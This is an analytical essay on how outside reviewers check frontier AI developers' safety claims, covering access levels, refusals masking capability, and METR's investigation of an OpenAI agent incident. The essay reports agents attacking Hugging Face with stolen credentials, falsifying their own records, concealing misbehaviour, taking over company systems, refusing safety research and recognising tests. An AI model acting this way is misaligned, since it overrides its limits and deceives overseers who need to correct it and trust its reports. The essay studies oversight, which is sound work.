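When METR published its pilot review in 2025, it conceded that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. One reply is that lying to a reviewer is risky for the developer. A written answer leaves a record, employees who know it is false may report it, and a reviewer who later discovers the lie can refuse to trust the company again. Financial auditors collect signed statements from a company's managers for similar reasons, though they are not allowed to rely on those statements alone.

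This is a fair argument against lies about facts that many employees know. It is weaker when only a few people know the truth, and weaker still when the answers are secret. Former employees and outside researchers cannot contradict a statement they have never seen, so publishing the answers, with their exact wording where that is safe, would make lying riskier. A company gains little by deceiving a reviewer about a safe model, but it has more reason to lie about a dangerous one, because an honest answer could delay a valuable product.

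The errors METR found appear to be honest mistakes. Anthropic gave a wrong answer about pressure on the chain of thought because of an internal misunderstanding, and the survey result came from a series of choices that each had some justification. The threat of punishment does little to prevent such mistakes, since the people making them think they are telling the truth. To find them, reviewers need access to the underlying records, such as the transcripts OpenAI shared with outside reviewers in 2026.

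Reviewers don't have time to check everything, but they can choose what to check without telling the developer in advance. Suppose a company answers 25 questions and three of the answers are wrong. A reviewer who picks five at random and asks for the records behind them has about a 50% chance of picking at least one wrong answer. If the developer chooses the five, the chance may be close to zero.

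## Access to models, safeguard-free versions and reasoning traces

Even complete records cover only the tests that the developer chose to run. A reviewer who can use the model can run other tests. What those tests prove depends on which version of the model the reviewer gets and how much of its reasoning the reviewer can see.

### From the public interface to the weights

Anyone can test a released model without an agreement with the developer, through a public chat page or an API (the channel through which other software sends requests to the model). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations that METR ran with no company involvement, all of Chinese models. But the public product combines the model with filters and other safeguards. If it gives no useful answer, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the model refused, was blocked by a filter,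 or lacked the knowledge to answer.

A reviewer needs the developer's permission for any access beyond what the public has. Testing an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ended, gives the developer time to act on the results, though the released model may behave differently. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before it published them. Developers also run models that the public can't use. For its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR had access to their most capable internal models.

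A safeguard-free version of a model lacks the refusals or filters that block harmful requests. METR calls OpenAI's version "railfree" in its reports, and Anthropic uses the term "helpful-only". Some reviewers also get the model's raw chain of thought, which developers often hide from ordinary users or show only in summary. With fine-tuning access, reviewers can train the model further on their own examples. The deepest access is to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

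| Access | A premise it can test |
|---|---|
| Public interface | The product on sale will not help a novice plan an attack |
| Early checkpoint | The company would notice a dangerous ability before it released the model |
| Safeguard-free version | Even if every safeguard failed, the model could not get a novice through this step |
| Raw chain of thought | The model did badly because the task was too hard, and not because it was holding back |
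| Fine-tuning | The model lacks the ability, and further training by a thief would not bring it out |
| Weights and activations | The model does not register a particular fact about its situation, so it cannot act on it |

Deeper access isn't always more useful. A reviewer with only the safeguard-free version can't test how well the safeguards work. That version is also the wrong one for finding out whether a model would misbehave on its own, because the company's staff and customers use a model with different training.

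### How refusals hide capability

Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks if it attempted them all, but refuses 80% of them. Out of 100 tasks, it attempts 20 and completes 12, so a tester who counts refusals as failures reports a score of 12%.

The tester could divide the 12 successes by the 20 attempts and get back to 60%, but that works here only because the invented model refuses at random. A real model probably refuses some kinds of task more than others, and the ones it attempts may be unusually easy or unusually hard. The tester knows for certain only that the model completed 12 tasks and refused 80, so its true ability could be anywhere from 12%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 92%, if it would have completed them all. The tester can't narrow that range by calculation and needs a version of the model that attempts the tasks.

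Refusals also distort comparisons between models. If the next model has the same ability but refuses only 40% of requests, its score triples to 36%. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and found that, of the models compared, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. A hacking test that counted refusals as failures could therefore have overstated Opus 5.5's skill relative to the others. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. That variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

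Whether 12% or 60% is the right figure depends on the threat model. For a novice who uses the public product while its safeguards work, 12% is closer. But someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters, and the developer can't close the account or fix a fault. The thief may also be able to train the model further. A threat model that includes theft needs the 60% figure.

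A threat model in which the safeguards fail calls for a figure measured without them, though the failure may be partial. In the contractor conversations that Anthropic left unfiltered, for example, the models could still refuse. The relevant figure then lies somewhere between those measured with and without safeguards. Because "safeguard-free" is too vague, an access agreement should specify whether the reviewer's version lacks the outside filters, the model's own training to refuse, or both.

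### The UK institute's case study

Access to reasoning can make a similar difference to the results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They could read the full chain of thought of the three Claude models, but not GPT-5's.

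They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who reviewed some of these judged them all to be false alarms. In most, the model had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. A reader could compare that justification with the reasoning that came before it for the Claude models, but had only the visible text and the model's actions for GPT-5. The finding of no sabotage is therefore weaker evidence about GPT-5.

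The gap matters more for whether the models suspected a test. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it may behave differently at work. The institute counted how often each model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test:

| Model | Reasoning switched off | Reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

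The rate for GPT-5 was zero. Souly and colleagues warned that they had less visibility into this model, because they couldn't read its reasoning and it generally wrote less text while using tools. The zero is still some evidence, because suspicion can appear in ordinary output. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in more than a quarter of cases even with its reasoning off. But when METR read GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, it sometimes found suspicion of a test there. METR used different tasks, so its finding doesn't contradict the zero, but it does make it risky to conclude that GPT-5 took the institute's scenarios for real work.

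The institute had no other measurement to use instead. It also showed models records of real use and of simulated work, and asked which were tests. According to the report's summary, all models performed close to chance when the simulated tasks were ordinary, but this comparison did not include GPT-5. The best of the three Claude models got 62% right. The Claude models could tell the difference much more easily on the sabotage scenarios, often because the situations seemed unusually sensitive.

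Even with full access to the reasoning, researchers could not settle every question about the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, and a refusal gives little evidence of what the model would have done if it had accepted the task. The reasoning did show that Opus 4.5 sometimes considered refusing, then concluded that it was overthinking and did the task. Souly and colleagues also acknowledged that a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident that it would not be caught.

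That last possibility would be more worrying if models could plan at length without writing anything down. In its study of the four companies, METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. Information about their architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without it. The written reasoning is therefore valuable evidence about elaborate schemes, but it is less useful for identifying a simple decision to hold back, which may take very little reasoning.

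### What reviewers got before release in 2026

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the better examples of access through an API. METR (2026) described a narrower exercise for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Neither examined biological weapons, so the table also includes Deloitte's older biosecurity test of Claude Opus 4.

| Model and reviewer | Stated access | Main question |
|---|---|---|
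| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | The final model and a safeguard-free version; raw chain of thought; a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software; answers to a questionnaire | How capable the model is at software and research tasks, and whether it could fully automate AI research |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR | An API for ten business days, which METR used to run five tasks | Whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or AI had already done so while the company was developing it |
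| Claude Opus 4, Deloitte | Three days with the standard version and one without refusals | How much the model would help someone make a biological weapon |

To answer its question, Deloitte needed a version of the model without refusals. This probably mattered less for Opus 5.5. One of METR's five tasks was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, which a model has little reason to refuse. Visible reasoning would still help a reviewer see whether the model was trying its best. Three weeks earlier, METR (2026) had specified that its ten days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 came "with visible reasoning". Every summary should be that explicit, since "API access" can mean anything from the public service to a safeguard-free model with visible reasoning.

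METR used Sol's reasoning traces and saw that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, and METR concluded that the model had some undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehavior. METR found this partly reassuring because the behavior was overt and OpenAI had caught it. It wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behavior, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not settle whether they had, because the reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

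METR did not report separate results for Sol's standard and safeguard-free versions, so readers can't tell how much refusals affected the measurements. The comparison would have been most useful in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which METR's tests did not cover. OpenAI treats Sol as having "High" capability in both areas, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

METR said it had not assessed Opus 5.5's alignment and did not intend its work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's system card summary said that the company's internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think an outsider had checked the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing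 Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives customers even less detail, saying only that external evaluators including METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release.

Access to a model is also of limited use once the tests are too easy to measure the limits of its abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A small amount of extra information from Anthropic gave some support to METR's judgment that the model was roughly on trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and used its own tests as a supplement. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

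### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Reviewers with black-box access can only send a system inputs and examine its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that reviewers need more. At the time, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box testing.

Their central argument is that a thousand harmless answers don't prove that a model can't give a dangerous one, because nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the tester has to guess which ones matter. This is a serious problem for reviews of risk reports, since a conclusion of low risk usually depends on claims about what a model can't or won't do. Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as the filters apart from the model. A developer who knows the test questions can change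 the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

White-box access, which covers weights, activations and fine-tuning, lets a reviewer look for a fault directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, a reviewer can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals. With access to the activations, the reviewer can also train a classifier to guess each user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier can't do this, the reviewer has stronger evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method is imperfect. A classifier may fail because the researchers chose the wrong kind, and one that succeeds doesn't prove pandering, since a model could represent a user's politics without tailoring its answers to them.

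Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but an ability that no longer shows up in tests may only be dormant and can return after further training. A reviewer who can fine-tune the model can check whether it does.

Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. METR depended on Anthropic for information about Mythos 5.1, which supports their case. Under their definitions, a safeguard-free model behind an API is still a black box. But a reviewer who also has the standard version can separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards, which addresses one of their complaints.

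*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets auditors put new questions to the system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but the UK institute's results suggest that this is too strong for models that can recognize a test. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, and said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

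### Letting reviewers in without letting the model out

The stronger objection to deep access is security. A leak could expose a developer's trade secrets and give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. Even API access to a safeguard-free version carries this risk. The key that attackers stole from METR in March 2026 gave access only to publicly available models, but a key to a safeguard-free version would have been far more dangerous.

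One option Casper and colleagues propose is an API that lets reviewers run their own analyses on the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Reviewers could first write and test their programs on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Such a system is hard to design because some outputs that seem limited would let a reviewer reconstruct the weights. A developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests. Casper and colleagues want a process for judging these objections, because otherwise the developer could refuse any awkward request on security grounds.

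Reviewers could also work under supervision in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to nuclear facilities, which are carried out by more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site reviewers can work more flexibly than they could through an API, and the model never leaves the building. However, they have to travel, and the developer may be able to watch which tests they run. If the developer's guards check only what reviewers carry out of the room, the reviewers can keep their choice of tests private.

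Contracts can add penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that this could reduce the risk to about the level that employees already pose. Employees may even pose a greater risk of leaking tacit knowledge, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. But Casper and colleagues doubt that a company could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as well as on its own staff unless the law backed those rules.

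## Time limits and limits on the questions reviewers may pursue

A reviewer with good access to models and records can still run out of time to examine them, or be unable to pursue a promising lead because it falls outside the agreed questions. The investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provides an unusually full account of both limits. They were examining an incident rather than a risk report, but the same limits would affect either.

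### The terms at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating on an unauthorized message board during a hacking test, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms outside investigators worked under and what they found about the attack.

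Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started at its offices that evening. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI later invited them back twice, for two days each time, so they had six days there in total. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

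The agreement allowed seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the hacking test contribute to their behavior?

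The first six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. The team read the logs at OpenAI's offices. They finished their first draft elsewhere, working from the draft itself and some supporting material that OpenAI had sent them. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

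The team and OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could publish the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The team paraphrased some of the others, but left one passage out entirely because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it.

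### Two hundred transcripts a day

The team's main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. OpenAI supplied 1,196 of them for the last two days. Divided among three people, that comes to about 199 transcripts per person per day, or less than four minutes for each in a twelve-hour day. The team had seen some of them on earlier visits, but the rest still come to about 170 per person per day.

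Nobody could read one of these transcripts in four minutes. METR wrote that many of them ran to many millions of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 60,000 hours, or thirty years of full-time work, to read them all. A reader could skip a lot of code and repeated output, but not enough to finish in two days.

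The team therefore had AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. The limit on how fast they could use the model then also limited how much they could read in the time available. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. At one million tokens per transcript, a single pass through the last set would have taken half an hour at the first limit and three minutes at the last. OpenAI's filters against hacking also interfered with the work until the company gave the team a version of Sol without them.

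The 18 person-days of human effort at OpenAI's offices were not unusually few for this kind of work. According to METR's online list of updates, one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026, or about 15 working days, attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. But someone looking for vulnerabilities can choose where to look, and finding even one is a result. The team at OpenAI had to explain what more than a thousand agents had done, and to conclude that the agents rarely behaved in a certain way, it needed to have examined nearly everything they did.

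### What the AI readers got wrong

METR called its AI analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The team checked what it could by hand but had to accept much of the rest unchecked.

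Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a description that made the code look harmless. The AI analyst that wrote up this episode did not make the agent's deception clear. When the team had a second AI analyst review the episode, that analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved of the plan. METR worried that such summaries had led it to view the agents' motives too charitably or to overestimate how well they worked together.

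Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice it lying, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. This matters more for some of the seven questions than for others. The team could check who wrote a message by finding it in the transcripts. But the finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depended heavily on Sol's judgment of what counted as hiding, and if Sol read the transcripts charitably, it would have counted too few cases. METR acknowledged that its searches could have missed much clearer examples.

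The deadline also limited how much of the AI's analysis the team could use. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behavior, but on the last visit they had too little time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. Those three covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks, all relevant to the agreed questions. On the first visit, the searches had covered only 10 to 30 transcripts each, and METR could no longer remember what all of them had been for. A random sample of 30 has about a 74% chance of missing a behavior that occurs in one transcript out of a hundred.

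METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors. But it said that without AI, nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available.

### What the return visits corrected

The two extra visits changed the report substantially.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the team could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board; later, about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | It could not draw confident conclusions |
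| August 5–6 | Answers about how it had put the data together, and faster use of Sol | It understood the agents' reasoning better, but had probably seen only a minority of their activity |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search | It had seen the vast majority of the relevant activity |

After the second visit, the team could estimate how much it was missing. It took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. For only three of those 15 could it find who wrote them in its transcripts. Because the sample was small, the true share could have been anywhere from under a tenth to nearly half. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The team's second full report to OpenAI, the draft of August 7, was based on these incomplete transcripts.

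The way OpenAI had chosen those transcripts was part of the problem. It had searched for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find an attack but makes it hard for an outsider to know what is missing. For the third visit, OpenAI included every transcript from the relevant test and dates that mentioned the main message board, a search similar to one METR had proposed. When METR repeated its test on the larger set, it found the exact action behind each of 93 messages out of 100 and probably identified the agents behind six more.

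With these transcripts, the team discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The team also learned that a recurring name in the messages, which it had taken for a phase of some large project, usually referred to an agent that had organized much of the others' work. If the team had based its report on the first two visits, it would have missed the tampering and misunderstood one of the main coordinators.

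The team got the extra evidence partly because it was willing to publish without it. On August 3, it sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data but offered to continue with what it had, as long as it could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting the data would take substantially longer. The next draft described the gaps, and OpenAI then collected a larger set and invited the team back. The right to publish such caveats can therefore partly substitute for a longer deadline, because a developer that dislikes a caveat can supply the evidence that makes it unnecessary.

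### What the dates and questions left out

OpenAI extended the time and supplied more data, but the dates and the seven questions stayed the same. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to a piece of its internal software that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are reasonable for a study of that attack, but the team could not investigate how OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, or how they went on compromising the company's own systems after July 13. It also could not confirm that June 26 was the first time a model had gained such access.

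The end date also weakened the evidence about the days in scope. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had obtained powers over its systems that would have made it relatively easy to alter or delete old messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the record in any important way, but it had no transcripts from after the end date to check.

The list of questions stopped the team from following at least one good lead. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took instructions from one another. Investigating this was out of scope, as was the broader question of how the behavior had arisen in training. The team was allowed to ask whether the hacking test had contributed, and it reported that an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit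 in the intended way. OpenAI was right to want that question answered, but reviewers who are allowed to examine the test but not the training will probably blame the test too much, even if everything they report is accurate.

The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. For someone assessing a threat model, these questions are at least as important as the order of events in July, because the answers would help predict what similar systems might do.

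Whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face was also out of scope, though news reports suggest they had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) noted that, according to OpenAI, the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) mentioned that researchers had since said OpenAI's agents used at least ten undisclosed sites.

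### The dispute over whether the investigation was worthwhile

Critics in the AI safety field welcomed the report but thought that OpenAI had excluded the most important events, above all the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. They also objected that three people were too few, that nobody had tested the main model, and that one of the models involved in the attack had analyzed the evidence. They argued that relying on such a model might be tolerable now but would fail in the case that matters most, when AI systems are colluding against their overseers.

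Others went further and said nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the same people next time. One critic argued that the team should have publicly withdrawn if it couldn't see how the agents' cooperation had begun.

The main reply is that early, partial access was much better than none. OpenAI was still investigating, and its staff made time during a busy period to answer questions and collect data. METR thought it very valuable to bring in outsiders that early and called the exercise an excellent precedent. If the team had withdrawn, the public would have relied mainly on OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day and which METR had not been allowed to check.

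This is a good answer to the complaints about time and data, since OpenAI provided more of both, but a weaker answer to the complaint about scope. Outside reviewers later examined some of the excluded topics. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. That work covered one of the company's safeguards, but not the training that produced the agents or the later attacks on OpenAI's systems.

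Withdrawing would have made more sense if readers were likely to mistake the seven answers for a complete account of what went wrong. METR reduced that risk by listing what it had not been allowed to investigate. But someone who hears only that there was an "independent investigation" would still overestimate what it covered.

### What METR had asked for

METR published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it accepted OpenAI's terms. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would ask what had happened and why, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

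METR said that to answer these questions, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggested removing part of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. By its standard, the work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation, which it thought could establish basic facts sooner.

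A fixed list of questions is easier to defend in a field where people already know what to measure, but Cotra wrote in September that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Reviewers may therefore need to change their questions as they learn more. At OpenAI, the team began searching systematically for falsified records only on its third visit, after follow-up work uncovered examples that an earlier search had missed. The team could do this because concealment was one of the seven questions. If the same work had uncovered a fault in training, the agreement would have kept the team from pursuing it.

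### The agreement with Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the three cases of unauthorized access by Claude models that the company had disclosed in July and a fourth it had found since. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was for eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension. Anthropic could therefore in principle refuse one, but it said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

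| Term | METR's proposal | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days, extended to six | Eight weeks, extendable |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts from within OpenAI's dates, almost all from the last week | Transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents |
| Models | All those involved | Sol, but not the main model | Not specified in the announcement's summary of terms |
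| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | Employees, who may share confidential information |
| Causes in training | Included | Out of scope | Not specified in the announcement's summary of terms |

The request for a wider set of records had already helped uncover a fourth incident before the agreement was announced. In July, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which led it to the fourth incident, from January 2026. The earliest of the first three was in April, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office, so Anthropic would probably have missed the January incident if it had collected only records from around the known ones. Anthropic then broadened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater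 severity.

Anthropic's change of mind is a good argument for giving investigators more time and letting them run the models. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. It concluded that their reasoning had been biased toward the simulation explanation and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The team at OpenAI could not run such experiments on the main model, so it had to rely more on what the agents had written about their motives.

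The members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date. Eight weeks from the September 9 announcement would have ended on November 4. In late November, the list of updates on METR's website included no report on the incidents. This is only weak evidence that no report existed, because the list also left out the OpenAI investigation. The two sides may also have extended the agreement. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered a different subject.

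## Nondisclosure agreements, vetoes and redaction rights

Before sharing sensitive material, a developer normally asks the reviewer to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep certain information confidential. A reviewer who signs one can't publish everything it learns. Much of the developer's control over the published text comes from this agreement, but some developers have had more control than it requires.

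### What the reviewer promises to keep secret

A nondisclosure agreement has to define what counts as confidential. A narrow definition might cover named subjects, such as training methods, or only documents the developer has marked confidential. A broad one covers everything the reviewer learns that isn't already public. Anthropic's right to redact METR's November review was broad in this sense.

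A lot of non-public information isn't sensitive. For example, it is hard to see what a rival could have done with the 4% failure rate that Anthropic privately gave METR for its scan of Opus 4.6's training tasks. But if an agreement defines confidential information broadly, a reviewer needs the developer's permission to publish even a fact like this.

Reviewers also have to decide which of their own staff may discuss the information. The rules METR (2026) described in February sort information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organization. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including what it can do, when METR will evaluate it and which developer made it. They refer to the model by a codename. METR also gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions. These are useful because answering "no" when there is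 nothing to hide and "no comment" when there is reveals the secret.

These rules protect the developer, but they also leave fewer colleagues who can catch a reviewer's mistakes. They can also hide the existence of a review, since METR's policy treats its relationships with AI companies as information to protect. If a developer blocks a review that nobody outside knew about, the public has no reason to ask about it.

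The developer still controls what it removed after a report is published. In late November 2026, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the cuts to METR's assessment of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. METR knows what is missing, but it presumably can't tell the committee without Anthropic's consent.

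Commercial nondisclosure agreements often expire after a fixed number of years, though many protect trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. Even two years is a long time in AI. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about five times its figure for GPT-5 a year earlier. Details of how a company trained the older model probably lose most of their commercial value within two years. An agreement could therefore let the reviewer publish trade secrets after a set date unless the developer gives a new reason for withholding them. This would be a bad rule for information about weapons, which can stay dangerous much longer.

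### From confidentiality to publication review

Publication review is the developer's contractual right to read a reviewer's text before release and to ask for or impose changes. It follows fairly naturally from a nondisclosure agreement, because a reviewer can reveal a secret without realizing it. For example, if a reviewer writes that a model did surprisingly well "for its size", a rival who knows how other models perform might be able to work out roughly how large it is. The developer is better placed to notice this, and the disclosure can't be undone once the text is public. The developer can also correct factual errors.

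A developer can protect its secrets by controlling only the passages that reveal them. A veto right, which lets the developer block a review entirely, also gives it power over the reviewer's opinions, including those based only on public facts. If the two sides disagree about whether a sentence is safe to publish, the developer could redact that sentence without vetoing the whole review. The case for a veto is perhaps strongest when a review's main finding is itself dangerous, such as a way around a safeguard that the developer hasn't fixed yet, but even then the developer could ask for a delay instead.

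### Five degrees of control

Suppose a reviewer writes, "The model solved 19 of the 20 tasks, so this test cannot show the limits of its abilities." The score is confidential. The objection is something the public would want to know. What happens to the sentence depends on the developer's rights:

| Developer's right | What can happen to the sentence | What readers can infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
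| Veto over the whole text | It never appears, and neither does the rest of the review | Almost nothing, especially if they didn't know a review was under way |
| Redaction without notice | The score disappears, perhaps along with the objection, and nothing marks the gap | Nothing, because an uncut text and a heavily cut one can look the same |
| Redaction that the reviewer may disclose | The score disappears, and the reviewer can tell readers that the developer removed something | Probably that nothing important is missing, if this reviewer normally uses the right |
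| Redaction that the reviewer must describe | The reviewer replaces the score with a note that the developer removed a test result supporting the objection | That the developer removed nothing the rule covers, if the reviewer followed it |
| Advance notice only | It appears as written, provided that the developer has already cleared the score for release | That the developer imposed no cuts at this stage, though the reviewer may have held something back |

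A contract that says a reviewer "must describe" redactions protects the reviewer more than one that says the reviewer "may disclose" them. If disclosure is optional, the developer can ask the reviewer not to mention a particular redaction, and refusing may damage the relationship. A reviewer who is required to describe redactions can point to the contract instead of arguing.

What the developer may redact matters as much as whether readers are told about the redactions. A right to redact any part of a review is almost a veto, since the developer could remove every sentence that matters. If the developer may redact only non-public information, the reviewer can still publish criticism based on public facts. It is less clear whether the developer could redact an opinion based on non-public evidence. The developer might argue that the objection in the example itself reveals that the model is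 very capable. To prevent such disputes, the agreement should specify that the reviewer's conclusions do not count as the developer's confidential information.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR gave the companies advance notice of the public text and control over their own secrets. Neal & Leroy (2026), who gave METR outside legal help in negotiating the agreements, described the result as private reports on each company and a public report of more than 300 pages.

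The work went in this order:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved which of its own non-public information METR could release.
4. METR wrote the public report.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy.

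The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR told them that the draft was a notice, not a request for approval, though it made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. METR called this arrangement "a meaningful improvement" over those in which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

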